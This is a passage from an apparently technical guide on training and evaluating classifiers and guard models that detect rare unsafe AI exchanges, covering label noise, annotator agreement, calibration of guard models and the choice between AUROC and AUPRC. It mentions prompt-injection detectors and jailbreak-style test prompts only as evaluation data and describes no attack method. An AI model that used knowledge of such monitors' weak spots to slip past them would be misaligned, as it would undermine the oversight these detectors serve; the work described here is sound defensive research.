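Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Label noise shifts and shrinks it by the same amounts for every classifier, so the classifier with the lowest balanced error on noisy labels also has the lowest on correct labels. Noise affects AUROC in the same way, so a builder can use either measure to find the best classifier without knowing how often the labeller errs.

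But finding that classifier takes much more data. In the single-pass set, α is about 0.981, so noise shrinks the differences between classifiers by a factor of about 54. The running example's classifier has a true balanced error of 5.5%, but its measured error on the noisy labels would be 49.2%, barely better than the 50% of random guessing. Menon and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one, and noise raises this limit by the same factor.

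Balanced error is essentially the only error measure with this immunity. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms needs a much stricter threshold than the one that minimises balanced error. Setting that threshold from the noisy labels requires an estimate of the labels' error rates or the base rate. The operator could instead choose it using a separate set of carefully checked labels.

### Errors near the policy boundary

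Labelling errors depend on the text as well as on its true class. Labellers rarely mistake a cake recipe for a bomb recipe, but they are more likely to disagree about a detailed toxicology question.

Labelling errors can make a classifier rank texts in the wrong order of risk. Suppose 0.1% of one type of chemistry question and 5% of one type of suspicious sales message are unsafe. Labellers wrongly mark 10% of the benign chemistry questions and 1% of the benign sales messages as unsafe, and they miss 5% of the unsafe items in both groups. About 10% of the chemistry questions and 6% of the sales messages will then be labelled unsafe. A model that learns these labels perfectly will rank the chemistry questions as more dangerous, although they are 50 times less likely to be unsafe.

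Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out what survives in this case. If each item has its own chance *e* of a wrong label, equal in both directions, then a threshold of *t* on the true probability becomes

*t* + *e* × (1 − 2*t*)

on the noisy one. Only a threshold of 0.5 is the same for every item. Minimising balanced error at a low base rate requires a threshold far below 0.5, so the 2015 result no longer holds.

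Errors can still leave the ranking unchanged if they become steadily more common as an item's true probability approaches one half and the two error rates meet a further condition. The 2016 paper describes this as a reasonable model of human labelling, since people err more on harder items. But the model requires labellers to be equally reliable on equally borderline chemistry and sales messages, which seems unlikely if the policy is clearer on one topic than the other.

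The guarantees also assume a flexible model. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that a linear classifier trained with common losses can perform close to random guessing, even when label errors are completely random. A linear probe may therefore be more vulnerable to label noise than the guarantees suggest.

### How often annotators disagree

Mishra and colleagues measured labelling disagreement on 1,050 of their prompt-response pairs. Two people and the language-model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each pair. The first person marked 161 pairs harmful, the second 103 and the judge 163. The two people agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, which implies these counts:

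| | Second person: harmful | Second person: benign |
|---|---|---|
| First person: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| First person: benign | 10 | 879 |

The two annotators agreed that 93 pairs were harmful, only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them marked harmful. Their overall agreement is high because both marked most pairs benign.

Cohen's κ (kappa) adjusts for this by comparing agreement with what chance would produce:

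κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on 77.9% of pairs. κ is therefore (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or 0.664.

The rarer a class is, the further κ and raw agreement can diverge. The next table assumes two labellers who each catch 95% of unsafe items, wrongly mark 0.5% of benign ones as unsafe, and make their errors independently.

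| Base rate | Raw agreement | κ | Share of one labeller's "unsafe" marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.8% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.9% | 0.62 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.02 | 1.9% |

As the "unsafe" labels become nearly worthless, raw agreement rises but κ falls. Mishra and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted κ of 0.851, which they describe as less sensitive to imbalance. For two classes, though, this measure is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it also hides disagreement about the rare class.

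The judge's labels matter most because the team used them for the whole dataset. Based on the agreement figures, the first person confirmed 138 of the judge's 163 harmful labels (85%), and the second only 94 (58%). A builder therefore has to decide whose reading of the policy is right before judging what share of the harmful labels are correct. These percentages may also differ in the full dataset, since the judge marked 15.5% of the audited pairs harmful but only 3.7% of all pairs.

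### False positives that were correct

Wrong labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited individual decisions by their own detector, which looks for malicious instructions in text that reaches AI agents. The 5,000 test records had labels inherited from their sources, and nobody had checked those labels independently.

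The full detector flagged 143 records that were labeled benign and that a simpler set of rules had not flagged. The researchers read eight of these, chosen at random. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe, so the detector was wrong. But one asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the detector was right and the "benign" label was wrong. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the test set's labels did not cover.

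Eight records, one of them mislabelled, are too few to estimate a rate. If the same share of all 143 were mislabelled, that would be about 18 records, and the detector's false-positive rate would fall from 11.7% to 10.6%. Mislabelling would matter far more for a classifier with a much lower false-positive rate. If a test set of 10,000 "benign" texts contains ten unsafe ones, a classifier that catches nine of them will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.09%, even if it never flags a text that is actually benign.

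### Correcting the loss

If the builder knows the labeller's error rates, they can change the training loss so that wrong labels cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give this correction for errors that depend only on the true class:

- loss for an item marked unsafe = [(1 − *f*) × loss if unsafe − *m* × loss if benign] / (1 − *m* − *f*)
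- loss for an item marked benign = [(1 − *m*) × loss if benign − *f* × loss if unsafe] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The corrected loss, averaged over the labeller's possible answers, equals the loss with the true label. On a synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels wrong. They also showed that suitable class weights can correct for noise when the goal is overall accuracy. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) extended the work to performance measures that suit imbalanced classes.

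For a very rare class, the correction requires an extremely accurate value of *f*. In the single-pass set, it in effect subtracts *f* × 10 million wrong marks from the 50,945 exchanges marked unsafe. With the true value of 0.5%, it subtracts 50,000 and leaves the signal from the real unsafe exchanges. With an estimate of 0.51%, it subtracts 51,000, which is more than the number of marks, and the unsafe class disappears. Natarajan and colleagues chose the error rates by cross-validation in their experiments, but cross-validation could hardly be this precise here. The correction is much safer when most of the exchanges marked unsafe really are unsafe. Correcting a measured base rate for labeller error is sensitive in the same way.

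### Removing or relabelling suspected errors

Confident learning looks for individual wrong labels instead. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which works with any classifier that gives probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class on items carrying its label. This average is the class's threshold.
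3. Count an item as mislabelled if its probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one.
4. Remove the suspected errors and retrain, using class weights that allow for the missing items.

Separate thresholds for each class help when the model is more confident about one class than another, as it usually is with imbalanced data. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if labeling errors depend only on the class and the model's probabilities are accurate enough.

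A new kind of misuse is unlikely to meet the second condition. Suppose the fraud examples described earlier consist of 950 phishing emails and 50 voice-cloning scripts, all correctly marked unsafe. The model has learned mainly from the emails and gives each script a 97% chance of being benign. If items marked benign average 95%, the method will treat all 50 scripts as labeling errors and delete them. The retrained model will be even worse at recognizing voice cloning.

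Other methods that trust low-loss examples have the same weakness. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that correctly labelled but difficult examples can have as high a loss early in training as mislabelled ones. A strict loss cut-off therefore discards good examples, and a loose one keeps mislabelled ones. The paper's method uses both the loss and how the model's confidence changes during training.

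Class imbalance makes the problem of wrong labels worse. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for handling noisy labels on seven sets of medical images. Selecting training examples by their loss dropped correctly labelled examples of rare classes and could do worse than ordinary training. The labels that a method flags as wrong also may not match the ones people would question. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found this mismatch between confident learning, a method for finding label errors, and human judgement on a standard set of small photographs.

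*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that deleting suspected errors can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than losing some data. This argument is more convincing for the benign class, where losing one example hardly matters, than for a subgroup with 50 examples.

Relabelling suspected errors is safer than deleting them. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) gets new labels for the examples that automatic selection discards. A safety team with 1,062 texts marked unsafe could have people reread all of them. But rereading only those texts can only make the class smaller. The team should also reread high-scoring texts marked benign, since some will be unsafe exchanges that the labeller missed. Reviewers who can see the model's score may defer to it on the unusual cases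 that the model gets wrong.

### An "uncertain" label

A team can let labellers mark difficult items "uncertain" and leave those items out of training. This keeps many doubtful labels out of the unsafe class, but it can also remove much of that class. Assuming the first person's labels were right, Mishra and colleagues would have lost 42% of the harmful pairs but only 1% of the benign ones if they had dropped the 78 pairs on which the two people disagreed.

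Excluding even a few items can remove a noticeable share of a rare class. The team dropped 56 of 42,000 pairs (0.13%) because the judge gave no clear label. If all 56 were harmful, they would make up 3.5% of the harmful pairs. Keeping uncertain items in a separate set for expert review avoids losing them.

Test results also depend on how researchers count uncertain items. The detector that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a text, block it or refer it for review. Without its optional language-model check, it referred 68.5% of all records. Its recall was 94.8% if referrals counted as detections and 0.8% if only blocks did.

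### Relabelling safe items as unsafe

A recent method for safety monitors changes labels in the opposite direction. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, tested it on simulated drone flights and a four-legged robot. A first model scores how erratic the machine's behaviour is in each short stretch of data. The method then relabels some of the safe stretches as unsafe, with a probability that rises with the score:

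chance of relabelling = the larger of 0 and tanh(*z* − τ)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the stretch's score lies above the average for safe stretches, and τ sets how unusual that score must be. The table compares the same network trained on the original drone labels and on the changed ones. The test labels were unchanged.

| Drone training labels | Unsafe share of training data | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
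|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3% | 0.873 | 0.498 | 0.670 |
| Relabelled | 3.4% | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.776 |

The higher AUPRC suggests that the ranking improved and that the gain in recall did not come only from a lower threshold. Ayotunde and colleagues suggest that the method corrects doubtful labels near the safety boundary. But a stretch counted as unsafe only if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and in the relabelled stretches its closest approach averaged 1.9 metres. Many of the original labels were therefore probably right, and the method may have helped by training the network to recognise near-misses.

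Relabelling could backfire on text, where a classifier should let near-misses through. The method never removes an "unsafe" label, but the unsafe labels it adds can outnumber the real cases. After relabelling, about 61% of the drone stretches marked unsafe had originally been marked safe. With the same change, a kind of misuse that made up 1% of a builder's unsafe examples would make up only 0.4%.

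## Turning scores into probabilities

Rebalancing, focal loss and label noise can change a classifier's scores a great deal while hardly changing the order of the items. An operator with a sample of correctly labelled traffic can often repair such scores without retraining. The goal is calibration, which means that for every score *s*:

P(unsafe | score = *s*) = *s*

If 1,000 exchanges score 0.02, about 20 of them should be unsafe.

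Calibration makes no difference to an operator who tries several thresholds on test data and keeps the best one, because that procedure uses only the order of the items. It matters when the operator sets the threshold by weighing missed unsafe outputs against false alarms, because this gives a threshold on the probability, and an uncalibrated score of 0.01 could correspond to almost any probability. Combining detectors also requires calibration, because a detector with inflated scores will dominate the average. A review queue that covers several harms needs calibrated scores too. A 2% chance of help with a biological weapon may deserve attention before a 50% chance of spam, but reviewers can make that comparison only if both probabilities are accurate.

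### Why expected calibration error says little about rare events

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts items into bins by score and averages the gaps between scores and outcomes:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all items in the bin) × |share of the bin that is unsafe − average score in the bin|

In the running example, a classifier that gives every exchange a score of 0.0001 has an ECE of zero, although it detects nothing.

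ECE can also stay low despite large errors among the scores that matter most. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 of the day's 10 million exchanges a score of 0.9, and only 100 of those are unsafe. The gap in that bin is 0.8, but the bin holds one exchange in 10,000, so it adds 0.00008 to the ECE. Some researchers report the gap in the worst bin instead, but that gap can be large by chance if the bin holds only a few items.

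The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for benign. It reflects ranking as well as calibration. For rare events, even predicting the base rate π for every output gives a Brier score close to zero, so a classifier's Brier score should be compared with the score of that constant prediction, π × (1 − π). *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* makes this comparison for models trained with heavy imbalance correction. The best model's Brier score was 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.0826 from giving every patient the average risk, though the test set had only 13 deaths.

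Comparing expected and observed counts is more useful. The scores of a group of items should add up to roughly the number that are unsafe. In the example above, the scores of the 1,000 top-scoring exchanges add up to 900, but only 100 of those exchanges are unsafe.

An operator can run this check on the highest scores with little labelling. If 500 exchanges score 0.2 on average, about 100 should be unsafe, with a standard deviation of about 9. Finding only 60 would be clear evidence that the scores are too high.

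Two regressions on labelled data describe the error in more detail:

- logit P(unsafe) = *a* + logit(score)
- logit P(unsafe) = *a*′ + *b* × logit(score)

The calibration intercept, *a*, should be 0, and is negative if the scores are too high on average. The calibration slope, *b*, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

### What rebalancing does to calibration

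Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used these measures to test undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 input variables and an event rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario they drew 2,000 training sets and made the classes equal in size. They then fitted logistic regressions with and without an L2 penalty and tested them on 100,000 new cases.

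Rebalancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. Rebalancing also made the predicted risks far too high. Without it, median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. The table compares the intercepts after rebalancing with the shift that the prior-correction formula implies.

| Event rate | Median intercept after rebalancing | Shift implied by prior correction |
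|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

A calibration intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. Because this error was close to constant on the log-odds scale, adding a constant to the log-odds nearly always removed it. The exception was undersampling with 24 input variables and about 25 events, where ordinary logistic regression could separate the two classes perfectly, so its coefficients did not converge. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also pushed the calibration slope below 1, which adding a constant can't correct.

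Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 women with tumours, 20% of them malignant. With a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data caught 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing the data or lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised this to between 69% and 75%, with a similar increase in false alarms. But a doctor who used the rebalanced models' risk estimates directly to refer every woman above 30% would have done more harm than good, under the relative weighting of missed cancers and unnecessary referrals that a 30% threshold implies.

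#### Replications with other models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the comparison with support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost and two methods that undersample internally. In all 18 of their simulated scenarios, models without imbalance correction were at least as well calibrated as models with it. A constant shift did not always fix the calibration of the corrected models.

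*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on ten real medical datasets with 605,842 patients. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The results for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of the people in the data, show when a constant shift is enough. At that prevalence, prior correction implies an intercept of −3.18 after full balancing.

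| Model | Training data | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Original | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| XGBoost | Undersampled | 0.83 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | Oversampled | 0.83 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | SMOTE | 0.82 | −1.81 | 0.82 |
| AutoGluon | Original | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| AutoGluon | Undersampled | 0.84 | −3.51 | 1.01 |
| AutoGluon | Oversampled | 0.82 | −1.36 | 0.62 |
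| AutoGluon | SMOTE | 0.73 | −2.04 | 0.17 |

The formula works well for both undersampled models and for oversampled XGBoost. For oversampled AutoGluon, a tool that automatically combines many models, it would overcorrect and make the predicted odds about six times too low. A likely reason is that flexible models memorise the repeated patients instead of raising the predicted risk for everyone like them. An operator who oversampled should therefore measure the shift on fresh data instead of calculating it from the class counts.

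Undersampling did improve the ranking of one random forest, which predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the improvement was probably not among the highest scores, where an operator looking for rare events would need it. The forest trained on the original data had a calibration slope of only 0.11, so leaving the classes alone avoids one cause of poor calibration but not all of them.

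### Four ways to correct scores

All the usual methods fit a curve from old scores to new ones, using labelled items that the classifier did not train on.

| Method | What it fits | Effect on the order of items |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | A number added to every log-odds | None |
| Temperature scaling | A number *T* that divides every log-odds | None |
| Platt scaling | A number added and a number that multiplies | None, if the multiplier is positive |
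| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | Creates ties |

Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks because it makes overconfident scores less extreme. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged for any *T*, so it can't correct for a difference between the share of unsafe exchanges in training and the base rate. If the base rate is 0.0001, an exchange with an average chance of being unsafe should score 0.0001, but after balanced training it scores 0.5. Correcting this requires a constant shift in the log-odds or Platt scaling.

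A shift is the correction that takes the least data to estimate. With *n*₁ unsafe examples and plenty of benign ones, its standard error is at best about 1/√*n*₁. The 95% interval for the corrected odds therefore extends in each direction by a factor of about 1.5 with 25 unsafe examples, 1.2 with 100, and 1.1 with 400. Platt scaling also has to estimate a slope, which requires unsafe examples that cover a range of scores.

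Isotonic regression needs far more data, since it estimates each step's probability only from the examples in that step. If 100 unsafe examples fall into ten steps, each step has about ten, and its estimate has a relative error of around 30%. The method also gives a probability of exactly zero to anything that scores below every unsafe example in the calibration set. With 100 unsafe examples, about 1% of future unsafe items would get a probability of zero, and no threshold above zero would catch them.

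A sensible procedure is to fit the intercept and slope together and keep only the shift if the slope is close to 1. The slope should be close to 1 when the builder's sampling depended only on the class and the model did not memorise its training data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues could safely reuse their training data for the shift because their models had few coefficients. A guard model may score its own training examples almost perfectly, which would make its scores look better calibrated than they are. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that recalibration requires fresh, representative data, and a small set may give a guarantee too weak to be useful.

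### A calibration set with no safe text

The calibration data for *Baszta*, the Polish classifier, caused trouble because it did not represent ordinary traffic. The classifier was tested on 520 prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards). None of the prompts is safe, and 505 of them belong to crime, one of the five categories the classifier scores.

An early version ranked these prompts fairly well but gave them low scores. Self-harm prompts scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.81 on ordinary validation data, although the AUROC was still 0.94. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted on the ordinary data, raised the average F1 over the five categories only from 0.18 to 0.22.

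For the final version, the developers fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the jailbreak prompts and tested on the other 348. The average F1 was 0.699, up from 0.493 with the raw scores and a threshold of 0.5. But the fitting data contained no safe text, so a low crime threshold wasn't penalized for flagging it. The fitted crime threshold was 0.025, and the temperature of 4.3 raised the crime score of a typical safe text from about 0.04 to 0.3, so the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

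The developers refitted the same model on about 2,300 texts from their validation data, which included safe texts. On the other half of that data, the average F1 was 0.952 and the false-positive rate on safe text was 5.5%. On the jailbreak prompts, the average F1 fell to 0.496. The operating point that detects more disguised requests also produces more false alarms, and the first test set could measure only one of these effects.

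Even the better operating point raises too many false alarms for a service like the running example, where a false-positive rate of 5.5% would mean about 550,000 a day. More than 60% of the mixed set is harmful, compared with a few percent of real Polish traffic, so thresholds that suit the mixed set are probably too low for real traffic. The false-positive rate also depends on the benign text, ranging from 10% to 86% on four other Polish test sets at the same thresholds. It was highest on social media posts that moderators had left up, many of which were full of profanity.

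*Baszta* concludes that temperature scaling transfers to new kinds of text where Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not. The experiments don't establish this, because only the temperatures were fitted on jailbreak prompts. A temperature leaves the order of items unchanged, so it can't raise the best F1 that any threshold could give. The reported gain from adding temperatures, from 0.603 to 0.699, probably comes from a coarse search for thresholds. All the published thresholds are multiples of 0.025, and without the temperature, the chosen crime threshold would be a raw score of about one in seven million, which steps of that size would miss.

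### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured ECE for nine open guard models on 12 test sets. The calculation used each model's confidence in the verdict it gave, whether safe or unsafe. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, by MD-Judge. Many of the models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

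A guard model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 17% on jailbreak responses from one model and 37% on those from another. Each group had only about 60 responses, so some of this variation is due to chance, but an operator who replaces the protected model should check the guard's calibration again.

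The team first fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble unsafe ones, and applied them to the other test sets. They also tried fitting them on 100 examples from the training data for one of those test sets. The table gives the ECE of Llama Guard 3 on that test set.

| Text | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 matching examples |
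|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred matching examples reduced the error more than 450 examples from elsewhere, but the remaining error was still large. On a test set where 44% of prompts are unsafe, 100 examples include enough of each class to be useful. A random sample of 100 exchanges from real traffic would probably include no unsafe ones.

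Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labels. The operator runs the guard on an empty input, then divides the guard's probabilities on real inputs by the probabilities from that run. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by 199. This cut ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a test set of 239 prompts that are all unsafe, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a test set where 31% of prompts are unsafe. The corrected guard called almost everything unsafe, which makes it look almost perfectly calibrated on a test set with only unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the method improved calibration on prompts for most of the other guards, but their averages include two test sets with no safe prompts.

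All of these figures come from test sets with a large share of unsafe text. Even a guard with a low ECE on those sets would need a correction for the base rate before its scores could be read as probabilities on real traffic.

### Calibration within subgroups

A classifier can be calibrated over all traffic but miscalibrated for every group within it, as in the earlier example where a chatbot and a coding tool shared one prior correction.

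Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap:

P(unsafe | score = *s*, item in group *g*) ≈ *s*, for every *s* and every *g*

The original multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a band of scores where the average score differs from the observed rate of unsafe outputs, shifts those scores by the gap, and repeats until it finds no large gaps. If the affected items make up a share *m* of the traffic and their average score differs from the true rate by *d*, each shift lowers the average squared error by *m* × *d*². Multicalibration therefore need not make predictions less accurate overall, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. This argument assumes the gaps are real,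 but in a small sample many will be noise.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much multicalibration helps in practice. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and looked at the group with the worst calibration. The algorithms did not improve on ordinary training for simple neural networks on tabular data, but they helped models that were initially poorly calibrated, and larger image and language models. Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, with much less computing and no settings to tune.

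Guard models are large and often poorly calibrated, so they are among the models more likely to benefit. But the largest language model in the study had 90 million parameters, and rare classes make the method harder to use. The original algorithm needs an amount of data that grows roughly as 1/α⁴, where α is the calibration error it allows, so halving α takes about 16 times as much data. In the running example, even an α of 0.01 would be 100 times the base rate.

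*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes how multicalibration algorithms have to round predictions to a limited set of values at every step. With ten probability bands of equal width, nearly all traffic would fall into the lowest band, where probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.05 count as the same score. Bands of equal width in log-odds would suit rare events better.

For most safety teams, a separate constant shift for each large group is a more realistic goal. Each group needs its own unsafe examples. If a group has fewer than about 25, its shift should probably be estimated mostly from the rest of the traffic, as in partial pooling.

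### Ranks instead of probabilities

Some builders avoid the problem by reporting ranks instead of probabilities, since a rank doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. Altman's heart-tracing detector, for example, gives users a percentile rank, and the heart condition is twice as common in one of its two source archives as in the other. A rank is also enough for a team that can review 500 exchanges a day and wants the 500 most suspicious.

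Ranks can also be enough to control how many unsafe items get through. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, studied software that checks passport photographs against 14 rules. They used conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels and chooses thresholds so that the set contains the true label for a target share of items, such as 90%. With one threshold for both classes, about 90% of all sets contained the true label, but only 37% did for violations of one rule. With a separate threshold for each class, that share was between 89% and 92% for violations of every rule.

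The method does not need calibrated scores. To limit wrongly cleared violations to 10%, it needs at least nine calibration examples of violations, and to limit them to 1%, it needs at least 99. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the calibration examples, and it does not limit the number of false flags.

To decide whether banning the users behind the top 500 exchanges would be reasonable, an operator needs to know whether 400 of those exchanges are unsafe or only four. Neither a rank nor a guaranteed recall provides that information. Percentiles also aren't comparable between sites. If one chatbot exchange in 1,000 is unsafe, the top 0.1% of chatbot traffic could all be unsafe, but if one coding-tool exchange in 100,000 is unsafe, at most 1% of that tool's top 0.1% can be.

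When base rates differ by site, it is better to store each score with the base rate removed, as logit(score) − logit(π), where π is the base rate in the traffic the operator used for calibration. Each site can then add the logit of its own base rate and apply the sigmoid function to get a probability, and repeat this when its base rate changes. This works as long as unsafe text is similar across sites and benign text is too. A site whose users ask many toxicology questions would still need its own labelled examples, because its benign text is different.

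## Measuring a detector of rare events

The classifier in the running example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A real operator has to estimate both numbers from labelled items, but a random sample of traffic contains hardly any unsafe ones. Builders therefore test on sets where unsafe items are far more common than in real use, which distorts some measures of performance but not others.

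### Measures that depend on the mix of the test set

Adding more benign items of the same kind to a test set leaves recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC unchanged, apart from random variation. Precision, F1 and AUPRC fall as unsafe items get rarer.

The table shows this for a classifier with the running example's error rates. The AUPRC column also assumes that the two classes' log-odds scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the AUROC is 0.995 in every row.

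| Unsafe share of the test set | Precision | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Even recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC can change on real traffic if its items differ from those in the test set. For example, the false-positive rate was much higher on expert chemistry questions.

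A published result that includes both error rates is easy to convert to another base rate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a prompted language model, GPT-4o mini, on 49 adversarial prompts and 1,000 benign ones. The model flagged 41 of the adversarial prompts (83.7%) and 7 of the benign ones (0.7%).

| | On the test set, 4.7% unsafe | At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
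|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| False-positive rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Precision | 85% | 1.2% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The converted precision is also very uncertain. With seven false alarms in 1,000, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0.3% to 1.4%, so precision could be from 0.6% to 2.4% even if the recall is exactly right.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers report AUPRC instead of AUROC when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on balanced data and on data with ten negatives for every positive. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, looked the same on both datasets, so a reader couldn't see that most flags on the imbalanced data might be wrong. The precision-recall curve dropped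 on the imbalanced data. It also separated two classifiers with the same AUROC, one of which put many more positives at the very top of its ranking.

AUROC barely reflects how well a classifier performs at the top of its ranking. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 0.1% cover a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so they add at most 0.001 to the area. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. Two classifiers could have AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.994 even if one catches most unsafe exchanges below that rate and the other catches none.

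McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the usual reasoning in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that both measures average the false-positive rate over the same thresholds, namely the scores of the unsafe items:

- AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all items flagged)

Here π is the unsafe share of the test set. AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of items flagged at that threshold, so it gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, whereas AUROC weights all mistakes equally. On this view, the choice between them should depend on which mistakes matter, and a class's rarity doesn't determine that.

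In one day of the running example's traffic, swapping an unsafe exchange with the benign one ranked just above it raises AUROC by one ten-billionth, wherever the pair ranks. The same swap raises AUPRC by 0.0005 if the pair holds the first two places, but by 100,000 times less if it holds places 10,000 and 10,001 with 500 unsafe exchanges above it.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing models by AUPRC favours improvements for groups in which positives are common, because items from those groups tend to score highest. A team that served both a chatbot and a coding tool could end up with a classifier tuned to the chatbot if unsafe outputs were more common there. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for general comparisons, but accept AUPRC for tasks like search, where only the top-ranked results matter.

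A safety team that can review only the highest-scoring exchanges has a task of that kind. Saito and Rehmsmeier's advice therefore holds for such a team, although the limited review capacity is a better reason for it than the class ratio. The AUPRC also has to refer to the right base rate. A builder can arrange this by counting each benign test item several times:

weight of a benign item = [(1 − π) / π] × (number of unsafe items / number of benign items)

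where π is now the base rate in deployment. On the TWGuard test set, with 133 unsafe and 532 benign prompts, each benign prompt would get a weight of about 2,500 at a base rate of one in 10,000. One or two high-scoring benign prompts would then decide the result, and no reweighting can supply the thousands of benign prompts that the test lacks.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Both areas average over thresholds the operator will never use, which is another reason to compare classifiers by their recall at a false-positive rate the operator can handle. If the running example's reviewers can check 1,000 false alarms a day, that rate is 0.01%. The builder scores a large set of benign items, finds the threshold that flags one in 10,000 of them, and counts the unsafe items that score at or above it.

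For the bell-curve classifier in the first table, the recall falls quickly as the limit tightens:

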